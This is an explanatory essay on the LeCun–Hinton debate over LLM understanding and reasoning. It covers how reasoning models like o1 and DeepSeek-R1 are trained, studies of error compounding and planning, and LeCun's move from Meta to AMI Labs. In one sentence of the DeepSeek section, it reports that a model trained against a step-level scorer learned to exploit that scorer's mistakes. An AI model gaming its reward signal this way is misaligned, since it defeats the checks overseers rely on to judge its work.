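# Reasoning models, LeCun's departure from Meta, and the debate over whether language models understand

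## What LeCun and Hinton disagreed about before September 2024

Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. They disagree about what that technique has produced in large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LeCun, a professor at New York University, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 and 2024. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 and won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio.

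The journalist Robert Wright calls LeCun the anti-Hinton, because Hinton is anxious about the dangers of AI and LeCun is cheerful (Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*). A technical disagreement underlies this one, and it mixes together three questions: whether LLMs understand what they read and write, whether they can reason and plan, and whether better LLMs will lead to human-level AI, a system with all the intellectual capabilities of humans.

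A model might understand every sentence in a repair manual and still be unable to plan a repair, or reason well about algebra and remain far from human-level AI. In a long interview in March 2024, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said that training on text had produced systems that "understand language" but that those systems do not really understand the physical world. So he and Hinton were closer on understanding than their slogans suggest. Much of their disagreement was about how much a model can learn about the world from text.

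### LeCun's case: data, computation and errors

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. LeCun thought LLMs had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form. He expected a whole industry to grow up around LLMs, but thought they lacked parts essential to reaching human-level intelligence.

LeCun's argument about the physical world starts by comparing how much data LLMs and children take in. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put the training data of an LLM at about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes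 alone, roughly fifty times as much as the LLM.

Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. The objection is fair, because successive moments of sight are nearly identical and the raw ratio of fifty does not show how much a child learns from them. LeCun replied that people do not write down what everybody knows, which is a stronger argument than the ratio. Most of what a baby learns about gravity, support and solid objects never gets into text, so a system that reads everything would still miss it. LeCun's favourite evidence was that LLMs could pass the bar exam, yet no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or clear a dinner table after being shown once, as a ten-year-old can.

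In LeCun's terms, the child acquires a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. The prediction only needs to include the details that matter for choosing the action. LeCun thought a machine could probably learn a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words. At Meta, he was working on a design called JEPA that would learn from video.

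LeCun also argued that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer, because each token goes through the same stack of layers. He made this point in slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, under a heading that said such models suck, and concluded that they "do not really reason" (LeCun, 2023). People, by contrast, take longer over harder problems. LeCun borrowed psychologists' distinction between System 1, which is quick and automatic thinking, and System 2, which is deliberate thinking, and placed LLMs wholly in System 1.

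This argument has a gap, because a model that writes more tokens computes more. LeCun himself told Fridman that the computation is "proportional to number of token produced in the answer". Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had already studied how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They considered transformers, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, that may write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate text, before answering. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the chain can grow as a polynomial of that length, then under certain assumptions about the network, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. According to a later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results confine transformers without a chain of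 thought to a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. With an unbounded chain, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

These theorems concern what the network could compute with some setting of its weights, but they do not show that training will find that setting. Still, they narrow LeCun's point about fixed computation to short answers.

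Longer answers run into LeCun's other objection, that errors compound. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 0.001, or one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of containing no fatal errors. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is under 0.01%. In his slides, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

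The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions. LeCun admitted to Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". Even if it holds, the result is very sensitive to *e*. If *e* is cut to 0.0001, the answer of 10,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under LeCun's assumptions, the length of task that a model finishes with success rate *s* is about ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy at each step. When *p* is close to 1, a small gain in *p* greatly increases that length.

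The assumptions also fail in practice, in both directions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, while context makes errors in the rest very unlikely. If 900 of an answer's 10,000 tokens each had a 0.001 chance of ruining it, the answer would be right about 41% of the time. But Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their model from other people's results and have not fitted it to any benchmark, so it shows that the decay could be slower without showing by how much.

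Sinha and colleagues reported results less favorable to LLMs. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this test, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, which is worse than LeCun's formula allows. This effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering, but no such model was on the market when LeCun made the argument.

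The remaining assumption, about recovery, matters most for a model that thinks at length. A mathematician who fills ten pages makes many slips and catches most of them. Before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that compounding errors show that a model may fail to carry out a plan, and that a procedure that checks each step and backtracks might rescue it.

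Bachmann and Nagarajan then gave LeCun's side a better argument than the formula. They drew a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point, and asked a model for the path to a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because each point after it has only one way onward. In training, the model sees the correct path up to the step it must predict, so it learns to continue a path already begun and gets almost no useful signal about the first step. A transformer trained this way failed even on new examples of the same task, and so did Mamba, a model with a different design. Checking the output afterwards cannot produce a plan that the model never learned. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed the problem in some settings, which suggests that the training objective caused the failure and that a different one might prevent it.

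### LeCun's test for reasoning

At a Meta event in London on 9 April 2024, five months before o1, LeCun described what an AI system would have to do to reason. According to the Financial Times (2024), in *OpenAI and Meta ready new AI models capable of ‘reasoning’*, he said that current systems produce one word after another without thinking or planning. A system that reasoned would search over possible answers, plan a sequence of actions, and build a mental model of their effects. He called this a "big missing piece" and said that Meta was working on it. His example was an agent that could book every stage of a journey from an office in Paris to another in New York.

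The Harvard slides use a similar trip in the other direction to show what LeCun meant by planning. The goal of reaching Paris leads to a smaller goal, getting to the airport, which leads to the still smaller goals of going down to the street and finding a taxi. At each level, a world model predicts the result of an action, and the system looks for the sequence of actions that best meets the goal.

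LeCun told Fridman that many such systems would arrive over the next few years, but on a blueprint "extremely different" from that of LLMs. In that blueprint, one network scores how badly a proposed answer fits a question. The system starts with an abstract representation of an answer and adjusts it in small steps until the score is as low as possible. A simple decoder then puts the result into words. Harder questions get more rounds of adjustment.

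LeCun also described a cruder way to do the job with an LLM, in which the LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate procedure chooses among them. He granted that this is also a kind of optimisation, but dismissed it as "incredibly wasteful" because the whole LLM has to run again for every candidate.

LeCun had made one claim about ability and another about design, and one could be right even if the other was wrong. A system that searched by writing out tokens might do much of what LeCun asked for in London without following the blueprint at all. He stated the claim about ability most bluntly in another 2024 interview, for the Financial Times article *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, where he said that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term".

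### Hinton's case: prediction requires understanding

Hinton began from the same fact as LeCun, that LLMs learn by predicting the next token, but drew the opposite conclusion. In a conversation recorded in April 2024 and published as Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he argued that to predict the first word of the answer to a question well, "you have to understand the question". Old-fashioned autocomplete offered "chips" after "fish and" because "fish and chips" had appeared many times in its data, but such counts don't help with a question that nobody has asked before.

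Hinton repeated his own account of how language models work in a keynote in Las Vegas in August 2024, a month before o1 came out. Buntz (2024) reports the talk in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*. In this account, the model turns each word into a set of features, in practice a long list of numbers. The features of the words in the context interact, layer after layer, to predict the features of the next word, and Hinton said of this process, "That is understanding."

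The account goes back to a tiny model that Hinton built in 1985, with about 1,000 adjustable weights and 100 three-word training examples. It learned to predict the third word. Hinton meant it as a theory of how people learn what words mean, and it combined two ideas that had looked incompatible. In the first, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are close because both are large, feline and carnivorous. In the second, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. In Hinton's model, the relations between words determine which features the network learns. According to a University of Bristol lecture abstract, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, the model stored no sentences but could complete ones it had not seen.

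From this Hinton concluded that people understand language in much the same way as LLMs do, and that LLMs are the best available model of how people do it. He preferred to call the facts LLMs make up "confabulations", the psychologists' term, rather than "hallucinations", and compared them to John Dean's testimony in the Watergate inquiry, which Dean gave without knowing that tapes existed. According to Hinton, Dean described Oval Office meetings that never took place, but was honestly reporting what he remembered. Hinton argued that people rebuild their memories each time, and that LLMs do the same. This parallel undercuts the claim that invented facts prove a model understands nothing, though the inventions are no less of a fault, and Hinton did not say they were.

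Hinton's best example is the riddle of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that the scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap makes heat faster just as more neutrons make more neutrons faster. Hinton took this to show that the model had found the idea of a chain reaction in both, and had saved space in its weights by storing the common structure once. The answer is good, but a single example cannot rule out that the comparison already appeared in the training text.

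The critic Gary Marcus, no ally of LeCun's, complained that Hinton had no real argument about understanding, "just an intuition" (Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*). That is too harsh on the argument from prediction, which gives a reason why a good predictor must represent more than word counts. It is a fairer criticism of Hinton's next step, which defines understanding as the interaction of features. If that definition is right, LLMs understand by definition, but the argument then depends on the claim that human understanding is the same thing. Hinton supported that claim mainly by pointing to the failure of the rival theory, in which people apply symbolic rules, and said its supporters "could never make it work". LeCun could accept Hinton's account of features and still say that a model has the features of words but lacks those of cups and staircases. Hinton partly agreed,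 saying in April that a system could learn a very good model of the world from language alone but would learn it more easily if it could also see and pick things up.

### What each expected of a model that thinks longer

In April 2024, Hinton expected LLMs to reason better as they grew, without any special machinery. He also expected that they would have to start learning from their own reasoning. People have intuitions, reason their way to a conclusion, and revise the intuition when the two conflict. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, similarly evaluated a position quickly, played out possible continuations, and corrected its evaluation to match. If LLMs did this with words, they could learn from more than what people had written. This was close to how reasoning models would be trained, though Hinton offered it as what ought to happen next and gave no date.

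LeCun's arguments conflicted on whether generating more tokens should help a model. Each token adds computation, which ought to help with hard problems, but it also adds another chance to go wrong. Unless the model could notice and correct its mistakes, a chain of thought 10,000 tokens long should have been close to worthless. LeCun's Harvard slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that LLMs are not good for, and he proposed a different kind of system instead. Anyone who accepted this view in the summer of 2024 would not have expected an LLM to get much better at mathematics by writing for longer before it answered.

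Such a model would not have weakened LeCun's argument from the child's 16,000 hours, because no amount of thinking can supply facts about the physical world that the text left out. Its failure would not have refuted Hinton's claim that language models understand, since he held that GPT-4 already did.

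## How reasoning models work, and how LeCun and Hinton read them

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model on the market, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is an LLM that learns by trial and reward to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave o1's scores but few details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is a better guide to how these models work.

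### How a reasoning model learns

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, an LLM that had learned only to predict text. Each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, each containing a chain of thought followed by a final answer. The program compared the final answer with the known solution or ran the model's code against tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for marking off its chain of thought from its answer, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

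The training algorithm then compared the 16 responses with one another. A response with reward *r* got the score

*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

and the algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are right, each of those scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference between them, and the model learns nothing from the question.

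R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps and generated more than five million responses. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a contest for the best high-school mathematicians in America, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper put the final score at 71.0%.) Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. To make R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added readable examples of reasoning, further rounds of reinforcement learning, and training on general tasks such as writing.

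After training, the model no longer uses the checking program. It writes a chain of thought before answering, usually a longer one when the problem is harder. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used for thinking, so each further gain required several times as much computation as the one before. LeCun's complaint that an LLM uses the same amount of computation on easy and hard questions does not apply to such a model.

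### LeCun's reading: a selector on top of an LLM

LeCun discussed the new models on the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025. As in London, he described reasoning as a search through possible solutions. LLMs have no mechanism for this, he said, so "you have to bolt this on top of it". One way is to have the LLM generate many answers and a separate system pick among them, the method he had called wasteful a year earlier. LeCun compared this to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking whether any of the results works.

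He treated chain of thought as a different trick, in which the model generates extra tokens and so devotes more computation to the question. He granted that it works surprisingly well to some extent, but called it "very limited" and said that "you don't actually get real reasoning out of this". His deeper objection was to searching in tokens at all. If you imagine a cube floating in front of you and turn it 90 degrees about a vertical axis, you can see that it looks the same as before. You do this by manipulating a mental model of the cube, without writing out several descriptions and choosing the best.

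OpenAI's AIME scores roughly test the first description, because they show the model's accuracy in one attempt separately from the improvement gained by selecting among several.

| Model and method | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one sample | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote of 64 samples | 13.4% |
| o1, one sample | 74.4% |
| o1, majority vote of 64 samples | 83.3% |
| o1, 1,000 samples ranked by a learned scorer | 93% |

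GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model before o1. Its single-sample score is given as 12% in the text of the announcement and 9.3% in the appendix. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 and taking a single sample accounted for 65 of the 84 points between the top and bottom rows, and voting and ranking added the other 19. Voting among GPT-4o's answers added only four points, because voting can't help much when most of the answers are wrong. Generate-and-select is therefore a poor description of how o1 got most of its improvement on this test.

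That description better fits OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. A version of o1 with extra training wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and a selection procedure chose 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, but in that case the contest's own grader selected the programs.

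A defender of LeCun could reply that the selection has moved into training, where R1-Zero wrote 16 responses and a program picked the good ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, made a similar point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He said that if the right answer is already among the base model's 15 most probable guesses, training can make it the first guess. On this view, the reward strengthens abilities the LLM already had.

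*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared pairs of models, one trained to reason and one not. The researchers gave both models the same total number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was right, which amounts to giving the ordinary LLM a perfect selector. The ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of fairly easy problems, but fell behind on AIME 2024 and further behind on AIME 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the gap widened because the later problems needed more sophisticated reasoning or because fewer of them had leaked into the models' training data. But the reasoning models also led on moderately difficult puzzles that the researchers had generated themselves, so sharpening is probably only part of what the training does.

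DeepSeek had tried something closer to what LeCun described, but gave it up. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes two failed attempts. One used a second network to score each step of the reasoning. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other was tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which needs a learned estimate of how promising each continuation is. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough estimator. The researchers warned that these failures did not prove the methods unworkable, but R1 matched o1 on AIME without either. The outside analysis *o1 a technical primer* infers that o1 also has no explicit search algorithm and instead learned to search implicitly as it writes.

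LeCun's charge of inefficiency has better support. In December 2024 OpenAI let ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of general intelligence, try a preview of its next model, o3. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small coloured-grid puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-4o had scored 5%, while the o3 preview scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The higher score took about 170 times as much computation and, by the foundation's later estimate, raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, whereas a person would do one for about $5.

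François Chollet, who created the test, concluded that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which was that LLMs could not recombine what they knew to meet a new task. He did not think o3 was human-level AI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also thought that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to this score, which LeCun could count in his favour. Chollet suggested, as speculation, that o3 searched among chains of thought with an evaluator to guide it, which would fit LeCun's description closely. The score came from a preview of o3 that OpenAI had trained on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. The result is also dated, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. Chollet was already calling ARC-AGI-1 close to saturated when he published the score, since a combination of programs that used little computation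 could reach 81%.

### Whether errors still compound

Reasoning models can recover from mistakes, which LeCun's formula for compounding errors assumes never happens. DeepSeek published a response in which R1-Zero, partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the beginning. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the first was not working.

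R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its scores rose, but this does not prove that length helped, because training could have increased both separately. OpenAI's chart is better evidence because it shows the same model doing better when it thinks for longer. If every token carried an independent risk of ruining the answer, the extra tokens should have made the results worse. So reasoning models refute the conclusion that long answers must fail. The algebra still holds for tasks where the model must get every step right and does not go back to check.

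In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues tested models on such tasks using four puzzles whose size they could vary. They took 25 samples at each size and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. Every reasoning model's accuracy eventually fell to zero on every puzzle. Near that point the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, though most had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help.

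Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that another of the puzzles, which asks for a way to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The study had therefore wrongly counted models as failing in those cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also argued that models cut their lists of moves short to save space. When he asked for a program that would solve the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle, several models wrote correct ones, though he ran only a few trials. But he also calculated that the models gave up well before they reached their output limits, which weakens his argument about space.

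A later paper, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), gives a more convincing explanation. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate. This would also explain why having the algorithm did not help in Apple's experiment: the models may have known what to do but made mistakes carrying it out. LeCun's arithmetic described this failure well, though it was a failure of execution more than of reasoning. It can also be overcome. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) starts from the same observation, that a model which must get every step right will almost surely fail in the end, but reports completing a million-step task without a mistake.

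This explanation does not account for one of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a row on the Hanoi puzzle, but it failed after about four on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Lawsen's objection does not apply because the puzzle with three pairs is solvable, and 11 moves is too few for occasional slips to explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few worked examples of the river puzzle. If so, the model was relying on solutions it had seen, as LeCun would expect.

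The models in the Apple study are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, in the essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), that the failures came from a quirk of training that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have. In Kambhampati's view, given in the same essay, newer models have raised the limit unevenly and mostly without learning the underlying algorithms.

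### Planning

In London, LeCun had asked for planning, and researchers already had a test for it, PlanBench, when o1 came out. In this test, a model has to find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran o1-preview on 600 problems with three to five blocks in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. It solved 97.8%, while the best ordinary LLM had solved 62.6%.

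The researchers then changed the words in the problems but kept the logic. When they replaced the names of the actions with misleading ones, o1-preview solved 52.8%, where no earlier model had reached 5%. When they used random strings, it solved 37.3%. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves and used the ordinary names, it solved 23.6%. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete but impossible plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds each. In September 2024, these results gave both sides some support, because o1 could plan much better than any LLM before it, but unreliably and at great expense.

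Reliability has since improved a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions more than 1,000 steps long. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planner. When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 dropped to 152.

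Gemini's chains of thought showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it lost only seven problems in total. These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that LLMs cannot reason in any reasonable sense of the word. His point about waste still holds, because the conventional planners ran on one processor core and typically finished in seconds, while the LLMs needed large clusters of chips.

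The results are less informative about LeCun's other requirement, a mental model of what actions do, because each problem came with a formal list of the available actions, the conditions for using them and their effects. In LeCun's terms, the researchers had given the LLM a world model, and it only had to search. To book a trip from Paris to New York, or clear a table, a planner must already know these things.

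Smaller models also struggle with a specific part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process. The pattern of right and wrong answers pointed to two separate abilities. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. They were only slightly better at judging which goals are reachable or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan, and even giving them files for recording dead ends and unexplored options did not help. This second ability requires an overview of the whole space of possibilities, and LeCun thinks writing tokens is a bad way to get one. The finding may not carry over to much larger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

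### Hinton's reading: thinking in words

Hinton does not see reasoning as an add-on. In a February interview with StarTalk (2026), he said that language models "actually do think", and that researchers had found they could train the models to "think to themselves in words". He gave the example of a trick question that asks the age of a captain whose boat carries 35 sheep. Many ten-year-olds answer 35, because it is the only number in the question and a plausible age for a captain. Hinton said that a reasoning model works through a problem as the child does and sometimes gets it wrong too, but "you could see them thinking", and he concluded that "it's just like people".

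This extends what Hinton said in April 2024, before o1, when he expected LLMs to improve by learning from their own reasoning. R1-Zero did learn from its own reasoning, but a program checked which answers were right. Hinton's later idea is that a model could learn without such a program, from contradictions among its beliefs.

Hinton and LeCun agree more about the nature of thought than their examples of the cube and the captain suggest. Hinton told StarTalk that people also think in images and movements. When he looks for a hammer in his workshop with his mind on something else, he makes a hammering motion to remind himself what he is looking for. He can accept LeCun's cube as another case of thinking without words, but his position requires that the words in a chain of thought serve the same function as a person's inner speech.

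The evidence on whether the written steps affect the answer is mixed. In a 2025 study described by Quanta, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much each step affected the final answer to mathematics questions. In leading open reasoning models, 30% to 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact", and removing half of them barely lowered the scores. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct chains of thought with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

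These findings count against Hinton's remark that you can see the models thinking. If a model can do as well with an irrelevant chain of thought, a sensible-looking one is weak evidence of how it found the answer. The findings count less against his claim that the models think, because 40% to 70% of the steps in the Northeastern and Berkeley study did matter, and people also talk to themselves in ways that contribute nothing to the result.

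The dots also complicate LeCun's claim that people reason in an abstract continuous space while LLMs reason in text. A string of dots doesn't describe a candidate solution, so any benefit to the model must come from computation inside the network, in long lists of numbers. Some of an LLM's reasoning evidently happens in an abstract continuous space too, though that doesn't make the space a model of cubes or boats.

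Kambhampati's explanation is closer to LeCun's view than to Hinton's. In 2024 he and his co-authors described o1 as an approximate reasoner. By 2026 his working hypothesis was that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. Bubeck told Quanta that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. Since 2024 OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models, so outside researchers have had to run most of these experiments on smaller, open models.

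## Why LeCun left Meta and what AMI Labs is trying to build

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as the founding director of its research laboratory, FAIR. He ran FAIR for five years and then spent seven as Meta's chief AI scientist. In November 2025, 14 months after o1 came out, he announced that he was leaving to found a company that would build world models.

### The departure

The trouble at Meta began in April 2025, when the company released its LLM Llama 4 and outside researchers accused it of misrepresenting the model's performance. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In the same interview, summarised by The Decoder, he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

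In June 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data company Scale AI, in charge (Cyprus Mail, 2026). LeCun, who had reported to chief product officer Chris Cox, now reported to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, some of them at FAIR.

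On 11 November the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta, and Fortune (2025) relayed the report the same day. He confirmed the plan on 19 November in a memo to staff, which Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) describes. A month later, Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that LeCun was already in talks with investors.

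The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, launched on 10 March 2026. Its notice, *Official launch* (2026), reports that it raised $1.03 billion and has offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore. The notice gives no valuation, but Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts it at $3.5 billion before the investment, or about $4.5 billion after it. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who once worked under him at FAIR, runs the company.

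LeCun told WIRED that he left because Meta wanted to do what other LLM companies were doing, "which is not my interest", and that he had told Zuckerberg he could work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". In his announcement, he said that independence would let the technology reach industries outside Meta's business. Abdullahi's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes his remarks to WIRED and reports that Meta is not an investor, though the two companies were discussing a partnership.

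In January 2026, LeCun told the New York Times about a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley, where everyone has to work on the same thing and other approaches get little room. He called the retreat from open research "a disaster". He made these complaints about the whole industry after leaving Meta, but the article, which also ran in DT Next as *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’*, includes Meta among the companies moving away from openness.

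Reporters have inferred other reasons. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that LeCun struggled to get money for basic research while Meta spent billions on new projects and recruits. The article also mentions his loss of influence after the reorganisation, tighter controls on what FAIR could publish, and political differences with Zuckerberg. LeCun has at least partly supported the point about influence, telling the Financial Times that you "certainly" don't tell a researcher like him what to do.

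### Why LeCun wants to learn from video

LeCun was still comparing an LLM with a four-year-old on stage in Paris in July 2026, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he again argued that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

In the newer version of the comparison, however, the child and the LLM take in about the same amount of data. The LLM trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, the size of some 15,000 hours of video, which is roughly what a four-year-old has seen. In LeCun's 2024 Harvard slides, the child had taken in fifty times as much data as the LLM. The gap closed because the estimate for text rose fivefold and the estimated rate of visual input fell from 20 megabytes a second to about two. LeCun's argument now has to be that the child learns more about the physical world from the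 same amount of data.

Fridman's objection that bytes of text and bytes of vision are not comparable still applies, because video is so redundant. LeCun replies that redundancy is what makes learning possible. If every byte were independent of the rest, a system could not use some bytes to predict others. When a hand passes in front of a cup, the cup is still there afterwards. The frames are redundant because objects persist, and a system that learns to use this redundancy has learned something about objects.

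The reply is sound, but it undermines the comparison. An hour of staring at a wall is more redundant than an hour of watching someone cook, and teaches less. If learning depends on the kind of redundancy, counting bytes can't show how much either the child or the LLM could learn.

LeCun's better argument is that text and video describe different things. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) summarises his view that language is already people's compressed description of what they know, so predicting it means modelling how people communicate. Predicting video instead means modelling how things move and what happens to them when they go out of sight.

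### How a JEPA learns

Video proved hard to learn from. In a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before prediction succeeded with text, and that he was surprised such a simple method worked so well there (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*).

LeCun explains that an LLM can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to each of the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A video model can't do the same with frames. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. He calls a probability distribution over all possible frames "mathematically intractable".

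A program can still generate plausible video. Diffusion models, which LeCun discusses in the same conversation, start from noise and remove it step by step, without listing the possibilities. His objection to generating video must therefore be partly that it is wasteful, because most of the detail in a frame, such as the exact ripple on a pond, is impossible to predict and useless for deciding what to do.

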